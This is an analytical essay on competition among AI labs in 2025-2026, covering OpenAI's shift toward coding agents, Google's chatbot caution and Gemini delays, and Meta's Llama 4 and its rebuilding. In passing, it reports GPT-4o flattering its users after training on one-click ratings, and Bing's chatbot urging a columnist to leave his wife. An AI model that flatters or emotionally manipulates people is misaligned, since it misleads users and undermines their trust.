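Anthropic's total revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, and OpenAI's was $6.7 billion. Claude Code accounts for only part of the difference. Its run rate of $14 billion in June was about a fifth of Anthropic's $65 billion run rate at the end of July, and most of the remainder came from selling access to the models. Some of those sales were to companies that build their own coding tools on Claude, so Claude Code's revenue understates how much Anthropic earns from coding.

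### Two emergencies in four months

Altman declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3. He told staff to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks and concentrate on the chatbot, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). In his memo, he asked for "better use of user signals", which partly meant training the model on users' one-click ratings of its answers. This method had sharply increased daily use at OpenAI, but it had also helped make an earlier model, GPT-4o, flatter its users.

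OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, told reporters that the model was not a direct result of the emergency (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). She was surely right about most of the work, since a lab can't train and test a major model in ten days.

The priority changed three months later. At a company-wide meeting in March 2026, Simo called Anthropic's rise a "wake-up call" and said OpenAI had to concentrate on coding and business customers, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she said. OpenAI's other projects at the time included Sora, a web browser called Atlas, new hardware, and shopping features for ChatGPT.

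OpenAI soon shut Sora down. The app launched in September 2025 and reached first place in Apple's App Store, but it failed to keep its audience. Closing it ended a planned $1 billion investment by Disney. Brockman also gave Kantrowitz a technical reason, which was that Sora's models belonged to "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT series, so improving one did little for the other. OpenAI kept image generation, which runs on the GPT architecture, and continued some of the Sora research for use in robotics. It also halted OpenAI for Science and shelved an adult mode for ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman*. Staff, advisers and investors had objected to the adult mode, so competition wasn't the only reason for the cuts.

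The two emergencies gave OpenAI conflicting priorities. In the first, it tried to make a free or cheap chatbot more appealing to hundreds of millions of people, and in the second, it tried to make an agent that companies would pay for. These customers want different improvements. OpenAI employees told The Information that gains in the model's intelligence no longer seemed to matter to most ChatGPT users, whereas a programmer who leaves an agent working for an hour notices such gains. A one-click rating records whether someone liked an answer, which is a poor guide to whether a large program still works after the agent has changed it. The two products also compete for chips. Brockman said in April that OpenAI did not have enough compute for even its two highest priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems.

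There is less evidence that the first emergency delayed work on the second. Codex gained on Claude Code through December and January, and in February OpenAI released a Codex desktop app and a new coding model. Both emergencies also took resources away from Sora, which helped the remaining projects.

The March decision also rested on information that Altman didn't have at the start of December. Brockman said that new models released that month raised the share of a person's tasks that AI could handle from about 20% to about 80%. His percentages are impressionistic, but the Codex team had a similar experience. In November, one of its designers judged that the models weren't good enough to launch the desktop app. Claude Code's revenue then more than doubled between February and the end of March. Sticking to the December plan after all this would have been a mistake. Still, former employees described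 strategic confusion in which compute moved unpredictably between teams, and declaring a second emergency about three months after the first probably made planning harder.

OpenAI eventually reduced the conflict by combining the products. In May, Brockman took permanent charge of an organisation that merged ChatGPT, Codex and the service for developers, with Sottiaux running the core products. The July app offered Codex's agent to ChatGPT's users. But Google was still gaining on ChatGPT. According to SimilarWeb, ChatGPT's share of web traffic to AI services fell from 86.7% to 64.5% in the year to May 2026, while Gemini's rose from 5.7% to 21.5%.

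### Why OpenAI started late

OpenAI's side projects can't explain why it had no good coding agent in early 2025, although Simo's phrase about side quests suggests that it fell behind in coding because it was pursuing too many projects. OpenAI launched the Sora app in September 2025, seven months after Claude Code came out, and Codex did much of its catching up while Sora was still running. With more chips, Codex might have caught up faster. Brockman says the field's problem is "too much opportunity", because almost any sound idea gives decent results. He doesn't describe OpenAI's range of projects as a response to rivals.

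OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft better explains the early years. OpenAI had less reason to build a programming product while its main investor sold one based on OpenAI's models, and the relationship later hindered its attempt to buy Windsurf. But OpenAI still built Codex, and nothing in the Microsoft deal prevented its researchers from training on messy code.

ChatGPT's success probably did the most to delay OpenAI's work on coding agents. According to WIRED, OpenAI reassigned the original Codex team before it turned to the chatbot, so ChatGPT can't explain that decision, but it does help explain why OpenAI didn't put together a comparable team for about two years. ChatGPT's success affected where people wanted to work as well as budgets. Ed Bayes, a designer on Codex, described the project in 2025 as a remote corner of OpenAI, at a time when an ambitious designer would want to work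 on ChatGPT.

A company can neglect a new product in favor of a successful old one even if it has no rivals. Competition from Anthropic seems mostly to have corrected OpenAI's mistake, by showing that developers would pay for a coding agent and where they wanted it to run. In December, competition from Google worked against this correction by giving OpenAI a reason to put its chatbot first again.

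### What Anthropic risked

Anthropic's concentration on coding looks wise now, but it could have gone badly. In September 2025 investors valued the company at $183 billion, about 37 times its annualized revenue, so they were paying for future growth. If models had never become good at more than completing lines of code, Copilot would have remained the obvious product, and Microsoft already had the customers. Anthropic might then have struggled to raise money for its next training runs.

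Anthropic also had no second business on the scale of ChatGPT, which has more than 900 million weekly users. Because ChatGPT subscriptions kept bringing in money, OpenAI could neglect coding for years and then spend another year catching up. If OpenAI had trained its models on ordinary company code in 2024, Anthropic could have quickly lost many of the programmers who used its models, because customers switch between models easily.

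The market for coding agents was also limited by the number of programmers. Anthropic has since expanded from Claude Code to Cowork, an agent for other office work, but in early 2025 it had little evidence that skill at fixing software would carry over to contracts and spreadsheets. If that skill hadn't carried over, Anthropic could have won the market for coding agents and still remained much smaller than OpenAI.

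## Google's release timing, from an unreleased chatbot to Gemini 4

The success of Google's search engine slowed its chatbot, much as ChatGPT's success later slowed OpenAI's work on coding agents. Google demonstrated a working chatbot in May 2021, eighteen months before ChatGPT came out, but didn't release it to the public. In February 2023 it hurriedly announced a replacement and made an expensive mistake. In 2026 it missed its own release dates for a flagship model and reorganized its AI division. Less than three months later, one of its models topped an independent ranking.

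### Why Google kept LaMDA to itself

The 2021 chatbot was called LaMDA, for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. In January 2022 its developers published an account of how it worked. Paid raters judged replies for quality and safety, and the team trained the model on their ratings. For each user message, LaMDA generated several possible replies, discarded those it predicted a rater would call unsafe, and sent the best remaining one. It could also use a search tool to check facts. The team found that increasing the model's size improved its conversation but hardly improved its safety. Even after training on the ratings, LaMDA fell short of human standards on safety and on supporting its statements with sources.

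At a staff meeting in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, and executives explained why they had held back the company's chatbot. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, said Google had to move more conservatively than a startup because a mistake would hurt its reputation more. People use a search engine to get correct answers, and these models produced false information.

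Other companies' experience supported him. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016, after users got it to post racist messages. In November 2022, Meta took down a public demo of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it produced convincing nonsense.

Critics also suspect a commercial motive. Google earns most of its money from advertising, much of it beside search results, and a chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to click on anything. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepMind, Google's London lab, had a chatbot a year before ChatGPT, but that Google would not let the lab release it for fear of disrupting its main business. The paper's apparent source is a post by Thibault Sottiaux, who spent nine years at Google and DeepMind before he joined OpenAI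 and took over Codex. He was in a position to know, but he now works for a competitor. The two motives are hard to separate from outside, since concerns about accuracy and advertising were both reasons to keep the chatbot private.

### ChatGPT and the Bard announcement

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview". It made things up too, but about 100 million people used it within two months, by one widely quoted estimate. Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business.

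On 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine, Pichai announced Google's answer, Bard. Only selected testers could use it. To promote it, Google posted a short animation in which Bard's list of discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope included the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers pointed out that a telescope in Chile had taken the first ones in 2004. Reuters reported the error on 8 February, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value that day as its shares fell by nearly 8%.

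Anyone at Google could have caught the mistake with a web search. This was careless work, and the race with Microsoft is the most likely reason that nobody checked. But the fall in the share price is a poor measure of the damage the carelessness did. Microsoft's demonstration also contained errors, including invented figures in a summary of a clothing company's accounts, yet Microsoft's shares hardly reacted when a researcher pointed them out about a week later. Investors seem to have punished Google mostly because they took the error as a sign that it was behind. By the middle of May, Alphabet's shares were trading above their price before the announcement.

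Google opened Bard to the public in Britain and the United States on 21 March 2023. The chatbot ran on a small version of LaMDA, and it couldn't help with programming until April. Reviewers generally preferred ChatGPT. By May, Google had moved Bard to a newer model.

### Whether the caution was a mistake

Bard's weak start makes it less likely that Google could have achieved in 2021 the success ChatGPT later had. If a version of LaMDA disappointed people in 2023, after nearly two more years of work, the 2021 version would probably have disappointed them too. OpenAI had trained its model to follow instructions of all kinds, including requests for code, whereas LaMDA's developers had concentrated on conversation.

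Google's stated reasons were also accurate, though incomplete. The first thing the public noticed about Bard was a false statement. In the same month, Bing's chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife, and Microsoft then limited the length of conversations. But Google overestimated how much people would mind. They tolerated false answers from a product that its maker presented as an experiment, and Bing's behavior did Microsoft no lasting harm.

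The delay hurt Google, though. Many people now use "ChatGPT" as a name for chatbots in general. Google's Gemini app had 950 million monthly users in July 2026 (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*), but ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, which is much harder to achieve. Google also lost Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on the chatbot and wanted to release it. They left in 2021 to found Character.AI. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license that company's technology and bring back its founders.

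Google had options between keeping LaMDA private and giving it to every search user. In August 2022 it began letting small groups try LaMDA on a few fixed tasks in an app called AI Test Kitchen. A larger trial of open-ended conversation, under a name people didn't associate with search, would have shown Google what people wanted from a chatbot and how they reacted to its errors. OpenAI learned both from its research preview.

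Google's decision to keep LaMDA private in 2021 was reasonable, given the model's faults and the record of earlier chatbots. Its mistake was reaching the end of 2022 without a tested product in reserve, which left it to choose between saying nothing and hurrying. Rivals had little to do with that mistake, since Google faced no serious competition from other chatbots in 2021 and its search business was doing well without a chatbot of its own.

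### One lab out of two

Google had two large AI labs in 2022. Google Brain was at the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California. DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, was in London and had considerable independence. Each lab trained its own large language models, so Google was paying twice for similar work, and one lab could learn something too late for the other to use it.

In March 2022, DeepMind reported that most large models were too big for the amount of text their developers trained them on. Its results suggested about 20 tokens of text for each parameter (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). About a week later, Brain presented PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per parameter. A standard estimate of training compute is six times the parameters times the tokens, which gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations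 for PaLM. By DeepMind's rule, the best use of that compute was a model with about 145 billion parameters and 2.9 trillion training tokens, which would have been roughly a quarter of PaLM's size and cheaper to run.

Google merged Brain and DeepMind in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. A new scientific board would oversee the direction of research, according to Google DeepMind's announcement. A single family of models, Gemini, replaced the two labs' separate language models. A year later, Pichai wrote in Google's *Building for our AI future* that the merger had helped accelerate Gemini and that combining the infrastructure teams had allowed "smarter compute allocation". Google then moved the Gemini app team into Google DeepMind so that researchers would get user feedback on new models sooner (Google's *The AI opportunity*).

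The merger solved only part of the problem. Researchers continued to work on two continents, which complicated decisions and frustrated people in both places, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). The merger also left Google with less protection against wrong priorities. Two labs with their own budgets can disagree about what matters, and one may be working on something the other overlooks. After 2023, a wrong priority in the Gemini team would affect all of Google's main models.

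### Gemini 3 and the neglect of coding

Gemini 3 came out in November 2025 and outperformed its rivals, prompting OpenAI to declare its own code red. The merger probably contributed, since the combined lab had had 31 months, enough time for several generations of models. On the *Q4 earnings call*, Pichai called the launch a "major milestone". Alphabet's annual revenue also passed $400 billion for the first time.

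According to a DeepMind engineer interviewed for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), Google had already been neglecting coding since the summer of 2025 because it was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Two other engineers also blamed this neglect for the delays that hurt Google in 2026. If they are right, competing with OpenAI over chatbots distracted Google from competing with Anthropic over coding. Gemini 3 was about to distract OpenAI in much the same way.

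Google did spend money on coding tools, and it used what it got from the Windsurf deal to build a platform called Antigravity. But Antigravity joined at least five other Google coding products, and DeepMind, Google Cloud, Google Labs, Android and the main engineering group were all promoting AI coding in different ways, according to The Star's *Google’s internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026). Kathy Korevec, who ran one of those products before she left for OpenAI, wrote, "That’s not a talent problem. It’s a systems problem." Google had merged its research labs but not the teams that sold the labs' work.

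For security reasons, Google also barred most employees from using Claude Code or Codex, which limited what its engineers could learn from those tools. Employees who tried the internal tools often ran into shortages of computing power. Some of the people building Gemini had permission to use Claude Code and did so. Google was collecting less coding data than Anthropic. Raj Gajwani, a former Google executive, told Bloomberg in an article republished by The Star that the company that wins at coding one year collects the data it needs to build the best model the next.

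Google began to correct this well before its troubles became public. From the start of 2026 it moved researchers and computing power to coding, and by April it had a special coding team, with co-founder Sergey Brin and DeepMind's technology chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, directly involved (Shao, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, 2026). That month Brin told hundreds of employees at a meeting that DeepMind had to move faster (The Business Times, *Race to regain AI model supremacy*, 2026).

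### The model that missed its dates

At Google's developer conference in May 2026, Pichai said that Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive the next month. Google missed that date and another in mid-July. On 16 July, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the model was months behind schedule while Google tried to improve its coding. Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 6% over the next few days, according to Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026).

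Accounts differ on the cause of the delay. Bloomberg's sources blamed the many groups inside Google that have a say before a release because the company builds each model into search, maps and YouTube. The technology commentator Siegler compares this with Bard and thinks bureaucracy has replaced fear as what holds back Google's releases. Other reports say the model wasn't good enough. Internal tests showed it trailing rivals in coding, and Google discarded several versions because they improved too little on Flash, its smaller and cheaper line.

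Poor quality is the better explanation. Google released four Flash models between May and early September, which also go into its products, so its approval process can't have been the main obstacle. Flash models were also easier to improve. Shao reports that they need less computing power to modify, which let several teams try different methods at once. The last of the four, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed about 74% of its runs on a test of realistic changes to existing software, matching Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at a fifth of the cost per task.

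Google's choice over Gemini 3.5 Pro was the reverse of its choice over Bard. This time it had publicly promised a June release and let the date pass. Kan and colleagues reported industry rumours that the model was about as good as Claude Opus 4.5 and worse than a leading Chinese open-weight model. If so, releasing it on time would have exposed the weakness that investors were worried about and left Google supporting a flagship that few customers wanted. Google was probably right to wait, but it made a mistake in promising June, since it could have shown the model in May without giving a date.

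Google could also wait without much harm to its business. In the quarter when it missed the June date, its search revenue grew by 17% and its cloud revenue by 82%. Developers' use of its models rose from 16 billion to 22 billion tokens a minute, although rivals were growing faster. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that leading on models is nearly a matter of survival for OpenAI and Anthropic, but that Google could do well without it.

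Google's researchers minded the delay more. In one week in June, Shazeer left again, this time for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, left for Anthropic. Employees told Nolan that people were leaving because they were frustrated at being behind, rivals were offering large sums, and they wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. One engineer described a long run of 60-hour weeks and said that people were burning out. The delay was only partly responsible for the departures, since the shares would have been attractive even if Gemini had been ahead.

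### The August reorganization

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up the daily management of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu took over the lab without the title of chief executive, reporting directly to Pichai. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), Pichai told staff that Google had to "accelerate all this work", and Hassabis wrote that he wanted time for the big picture because human-level AI was close. Dean left the same day to start a company with three other senior researchers, including Oriol Vinyals, another of Gemini's leaders. Alphabet's shares fell about 5% (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

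The change also concentrated power in California. Kavukcuoglu and Sebastian Borgeaud, who led the new coding team, had both moved from London to Mountain View. At a meeting on 6 August, employees learned that some teams would move from DeepMind to other parts of Google. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing its independence. A Google spokesperson denied that power was moving to Mountain View and said the lab would keep its research autonomy.

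Two days after the announcement, Kan and colleagues wrote that DeepMind was "no longer a frontier lab" and that its odds of having the best model again had "dropped to zero". They blamed a slow, timid culture and argued that people excited about the next Gemini would not be reorganizing or leaving. They also noted that Google was selling Anthropic more than a fifth of the AI chips it planned to ship between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027.

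### Gemini 4

The forecast held for twelve weeks, until Google gave selected users Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. It was Google's first model above the Flash class in more than seven months. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), it tied with GPT-6 Astra on the general index and put Google back among the top three labs. Argon scored 57% on a test of agents working in a terminal, compared with about 4% for Google's previous large model. Its hallucination rate was 15%, against 51% for Astra. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that everyone could use the model.

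Gemini 4 Carbon followed on 28 October and took first place on the index, again while only selected users had access (Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026)). It led in reasoning, knowledge and science but ranked second to Claude Opus 5.5 as a coding agent, and several models beat it at office work. By mid-November, new models from Anthropic and OpenAI had passed it, so it held first place for three weeks at most.

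Google released Gemini 4 Neon to the public on 18 November. It came third overall, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. As a coding agent, however, it scored 59 points in Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), while Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each scored 58 at about twice the cost per task. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that Neon also replaced Argon in the Gemini app, little more than a month after Argon had opened to everyone.

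### Whether the reorganization caused the recovery

The reorganization is unlikely to have produced Gemini 4. Google said on 21 July, in *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*, that it had started its "most ambitious pre-training run yet" for the model. That was 15 days before Hassabis stepped back and 71 days before Argon appeared. A lab settles a model's size and design before such a run begins, after months of preparing data and small experiments.

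Google's leaders also knew what Gemini 4 needed. In July, Pichai told analysts that the next generation would require "much larger base models", that coding had to improve, and that Google's own AI research had priority for its chips (9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026)). The coding team had been working since April. Both likely causes of the recovery, a bigger pretraining run and better training for coding, were therefore in place before August.

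The new management could still have affected the last eight weeks. Kavukcuoglu could have moved chips to the final stages of training, settled arguments about which version to release, or decided to offer Argon to a small group first. Gemini 4 came out earlier than 9to5Google's estimate of November or December, but that estimate was only an extrapolation from Google's past releases.

A better argument for crediting the reorganization is that it started long before it was announced. When the labs merged in 2023, Zoubin Ghahramani, who had led Brain, began reporting to Kavukcuoglu. In June 2025, Semafor's *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments* reported Kavukcuoglu's promotion and planned move to California. Hassabis wrote in August that Gemini was in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues, "as they have been for a while". A transfer of control over a year or more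 would have had time to shape Gemini 4. But Kavukcuoglu was also gaining control while Google neglected coding and Gemini 3.5 Pro fell behind, so anyone who credits the transfer for the recovery should also partly blame it for the slip.

Kan and colleagues mistakenly treated the departures as evidence about a model they hadn't seen. Hassabis was right when he mentioned "great progress" on Gemini 4 in his memo, though it was easy to dismiss as the sort of thing executives write. Kan and colleagues' longer-term argument is still untested, because most of the chips Google is selling to Anthropic had yet to ship when Gemini 4 came out, and the researchers who left in June and August had already done much of their work on the model. Any harm from losing them, or benefit from the new management, is more likely to show in the next large model Google trains from scratch.

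## Meta's Llama 4 and the rebuilding that followed

In 2026 Google let a promised date pass because its flagship model wasn't good enough. Meta had faced a similar choice in April 2025 and released its Llama 4 models anyway. Developers were disappointed and accused the company of exaggerating how good the models were. Meta then put new people in charge of its AI work, sharply increased its spending, and stopped giving away its best models.

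### Why Meta gave its models away

Llama was a family of open-weight models, so anyone could download the trained parameters and run them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the strategy in a July 2024 essay. OpenAI charges for access to its models, so giving them away would ruin its business, but Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising. Free models would also make it harder for a rival to control the technology that Meta's apps depend on, the way Apple controls the iPhone. And if developers everywhere built on Llama, Meta could use their tools and improvements.

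The last benefit required Llama to be the best free model, or close to it, because developers can easily switch to another. Zuckerberg predicted in the same essay that Llama would become the most advanced model in the industry starting in 2025.

DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, was also free to download, and its licence had fewer restrictions than Llama's. Its base model, V3, took far less compute to train than Meta's largest model at the time. V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the estimate used for Google's PaLM. Meta's model had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, more than eleven times as many. V3 matched or beat it on most of DeepSeek's published tests.

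This was a problem for Meta because it wanted developers to build on Llama in particular, and they now had a better free alternative. It would have been good news if Meta had only wanted cheap AI for its own apps. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued publicly that open models were overtaking closed ones and that DeepSeek had benefited from Llama.

Meta set up four "war rooms" of engineers to study DeepSeek, according to a report by The Information summarized in *Meta is reportedly scrambling ‘war rooms’ of engineers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The news site The Decoder reported that two teams studied how DeepSeek had cut its costs, a third studied what data it had used, and a fourth worked on redesigning Meta's models. Executives feared that the next Llama would be worse than DeepSeek's model. Meta played this down in a reply that Windows Central used for the title of its article,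 *We regularly evaluate all competitive models*.

### What was new in Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. The company had reportedly delayed them several times because they missed its technical targets, according to The Letter Two's *Meta Launches Llama 4 Scout and Maverick* (2025).

The Llama 4 models were Meta's first with a "mixture of experts" design, which DeepSeek also used. Earlier Llama models used every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses 17 billion, about 4%, for each token. It needs enough memory for all 400 billion, but each answer takes far less computation than if it used them all. Meta said in its launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), that Maverick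 performed about as well as DeepSeek V3 on reasoning and coding with less than half the active parameters.

Meta changed much else at the same time. It trained the models on text, images and video together from the start, used a new method for choosing training settings, and rebuilt its post-training, discarding more than half the examples as too easy. It advertised that Scout could take in 10 million tokens at once, although it had trained the model on stretches of only 256,000. Meta's evidence included a test of whether the model could find one planted fact in a very long text, which is much easier than following an argument through it. Each change was defensible, but making so many at once meant that engineers would struggle to find the cause if the models turned out badly.

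Neither model was a reasoning model, although OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic had all released one by then. According to Engadget's *Meta introduces Llama 4 with two new AI models available now*, Zuckerberg said people would hear about a Llama 4 reasoning model "in the next month". Meta never released it. The lack of a reasoning model was probably the most damaging gap, because developers were already using such models for mathematics and programming.

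### The leaderboard and the benchmarks

In its launch announcement, Meta reported that Maverick had scored 1417, enough for second place, on LMArena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version" but didn't explain in the announcement that it had tuned this version for conversation or that developers couldn't download it. The experimental version gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. LMArena's operators said Meta should have been clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to voters, and they changed their rules. When they tested the version that Meta had released, it ranked 32nd.

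Meta had also privately tested 27 versions on LMArena in the run-up to Llama 4, according to a later count by researchers led by a team at Cohere, another AI company. Testing that many versions inflates the best score even if none of them is tuned for voters. If 27 equally good models have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points above the models' true level.

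Meta confirmed that the leaderboard version was optimized for chat. Independent testers also had trouble reproducing Meta's other results, according to Briefly's *Yann LeCun*. Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI group, blamed differences between the cloud services running the models. He also denied a rumor that Meta had trained the models on the test questions.

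LeCun made a broader accusation in a Financial Times interview after announcing that he was leaving Meta. He said the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. If so, no single model had achieved the set of scores that Meta published. LeCun was senior enough to know, but he worked in Meta's research lab rather than on Llama. He was also starting a company to pursue a different kind of AI, and Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* describes his clashes with Meta's leadership over research direction. His account makes wider manipulation more likely, though Meta admitted at the time only to the leaderboard version.

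### Behemoth

Meta never released Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. It had nearly two trillion parameters and used 288 billion of them for each token. In April 2025, Meta announced that Behemoth was still training but already beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had postponed the release to the autumn or later because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. According to Lockwood's technical notes, *Llama 4*, Meta abandoned Behemoth because it performed poorly.

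Lack of chips doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Pretraining Behemoth on 30 trillion tokens required about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta reported using 32,000 chips at 390 trillion operations per second each, which would finish the pretraining in about seven weeks. Post-training was harder, and Meta wrote that it had to overhaul its methods for a model this large and discard 95% of one set of training examples.

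Behemoth's weaknesses may have affected the smaller models too. Meta trained Maverick partly by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce the predictions of a larger one, in this case Behemoth. Weaker predictions from Behemoth would have given Maverick less to learn from.

### Buying a new lab

In June 2025, about ten weeks after the Llama 4 release, Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Meta received a 49% stake, and Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta. The investment was nearly three times what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

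The purchase, which Meta made mainly to hire Wang and a small group of his colleagues, also damaged Scale's business. OpenAI wound down its work with Scale and Google reportedly planned to do the same, since neither wanted a company partly owned by a competitor handling its data. The next month Scale laid off about 200 employees.

On 30 June Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Wang in charge, and named eleven researchers hired from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* described pay packages in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and "seemingly even billions" in exceptional cases. The New York Times reported that one young researcher, Matt Deitke, accepted about $250 million over four years. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta offered another researcher, Andrew Tulloch, up to $1.5 billion over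 at least six years. Meta called that description inaccurate.

Such sums can make sense for a company with far more chips than good ideas for using them. Deitke's package is $62.5 million a year, or about 0.04% of the $140 billion that Meta expects to spend on data centers and other capital projects in 2026. If half of that spending benefits AI research, a researcher who makes the equipment 0.1% more productive roughly covers their own pay. But few people can predict which researcher will do this, and large offers to newcomers can upset existing staff. Some of Meta's recruits left within weeks, and in October 2025 the company cut about 600 jobs from its older AI teams.

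LeCun, who had to report to Wang, doubted that Meta had chosen the right leader. Ngo (2026), in *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’*, quotes him saying that Wang learned fast but had "no experience with research". This was a reasonable concern about someone who had built a data business. But Meta had given the job of chief scientist to Shengjia Zhao, who had worked on ChatGPT and GPT-4 at OpenAI, so Wang didn't have to make the scientific decisions alone.

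### Closed models, and a partial return to open weights

Zuckerberg also changed his position on open weights. At the end of July 2025, he wrote that the risks of superintelligence meant Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). Safety may have been a real concern, but Meta also had a commercial reason, since DeepSeek had just shown that a rival could learn from Llama and then attract its users.

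The new lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026, a year after Llama 4. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented it as a reasoning model that could use tools and direct several agents. Meta kept the model's weights private. A July update, described in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, improved coding and computer use and put more emphasis on efficiency.

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Davison, *Meta launches open AI model*, 2026). Meta stored each parameter in four bits, which cut the memory needed from about 55 gigabytes to under 20 (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). An ordinary computer with one good graphics card could then run it. In Meta's tests, the model beat others of similar size from Google and Alibaba on half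 of about two dozen benchmarks.

In an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg argued that the greatest danger from AI was that one company or government might control it. He promised that everyone would have "free or affordable access" to Meta's tools, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), and that Meta would soon release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. He also wanted the United States to lead in open-weight models, where Chinese companies were ahead (Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026)).

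Meta released those weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, as PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. The licence limits some commercial use. Three days earlier, Meta had launched a more powerful model, Muse Wonder, and kept its weights private. Meta now appears to sell access to its newest model while giving away an older one. This still helps developers, but it won't make Meta's best technology the common standard, which was Zuckerberg's hope in 2024.

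### From low prices to the frontier

Meta's summer models competed mostly on price. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* reported in August 2026 that the models performed competitively at far lower cost, though a Meta employee said the company still felt behind the frontier labs. Aleinikov's *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Muse Spark Open scored 39 on Artificial Analysis's general index, against 45 for Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and 44 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Muse Spark Open cost $0.84 per task, compared with about $2 for the two Chinese models. That makes it a good deal for routine work, but not for tasks that only a better model can finish.

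Meta tried to reach the frontier with Muse Wonder, released on 12 October. It cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, in line with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (SnipVote's *Meta releases its first frontier model, Muse Wonder* (2026)). Only subscribers to Meta's coding agent could use a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. A month later, the top three models on Artificial Analysis's index still came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

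Meta then went back to competing on price. Its *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (9 November 2026) says Muse Ember matches the best score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost, although Meta estimated Ember's costs itself.

### What the spending bought

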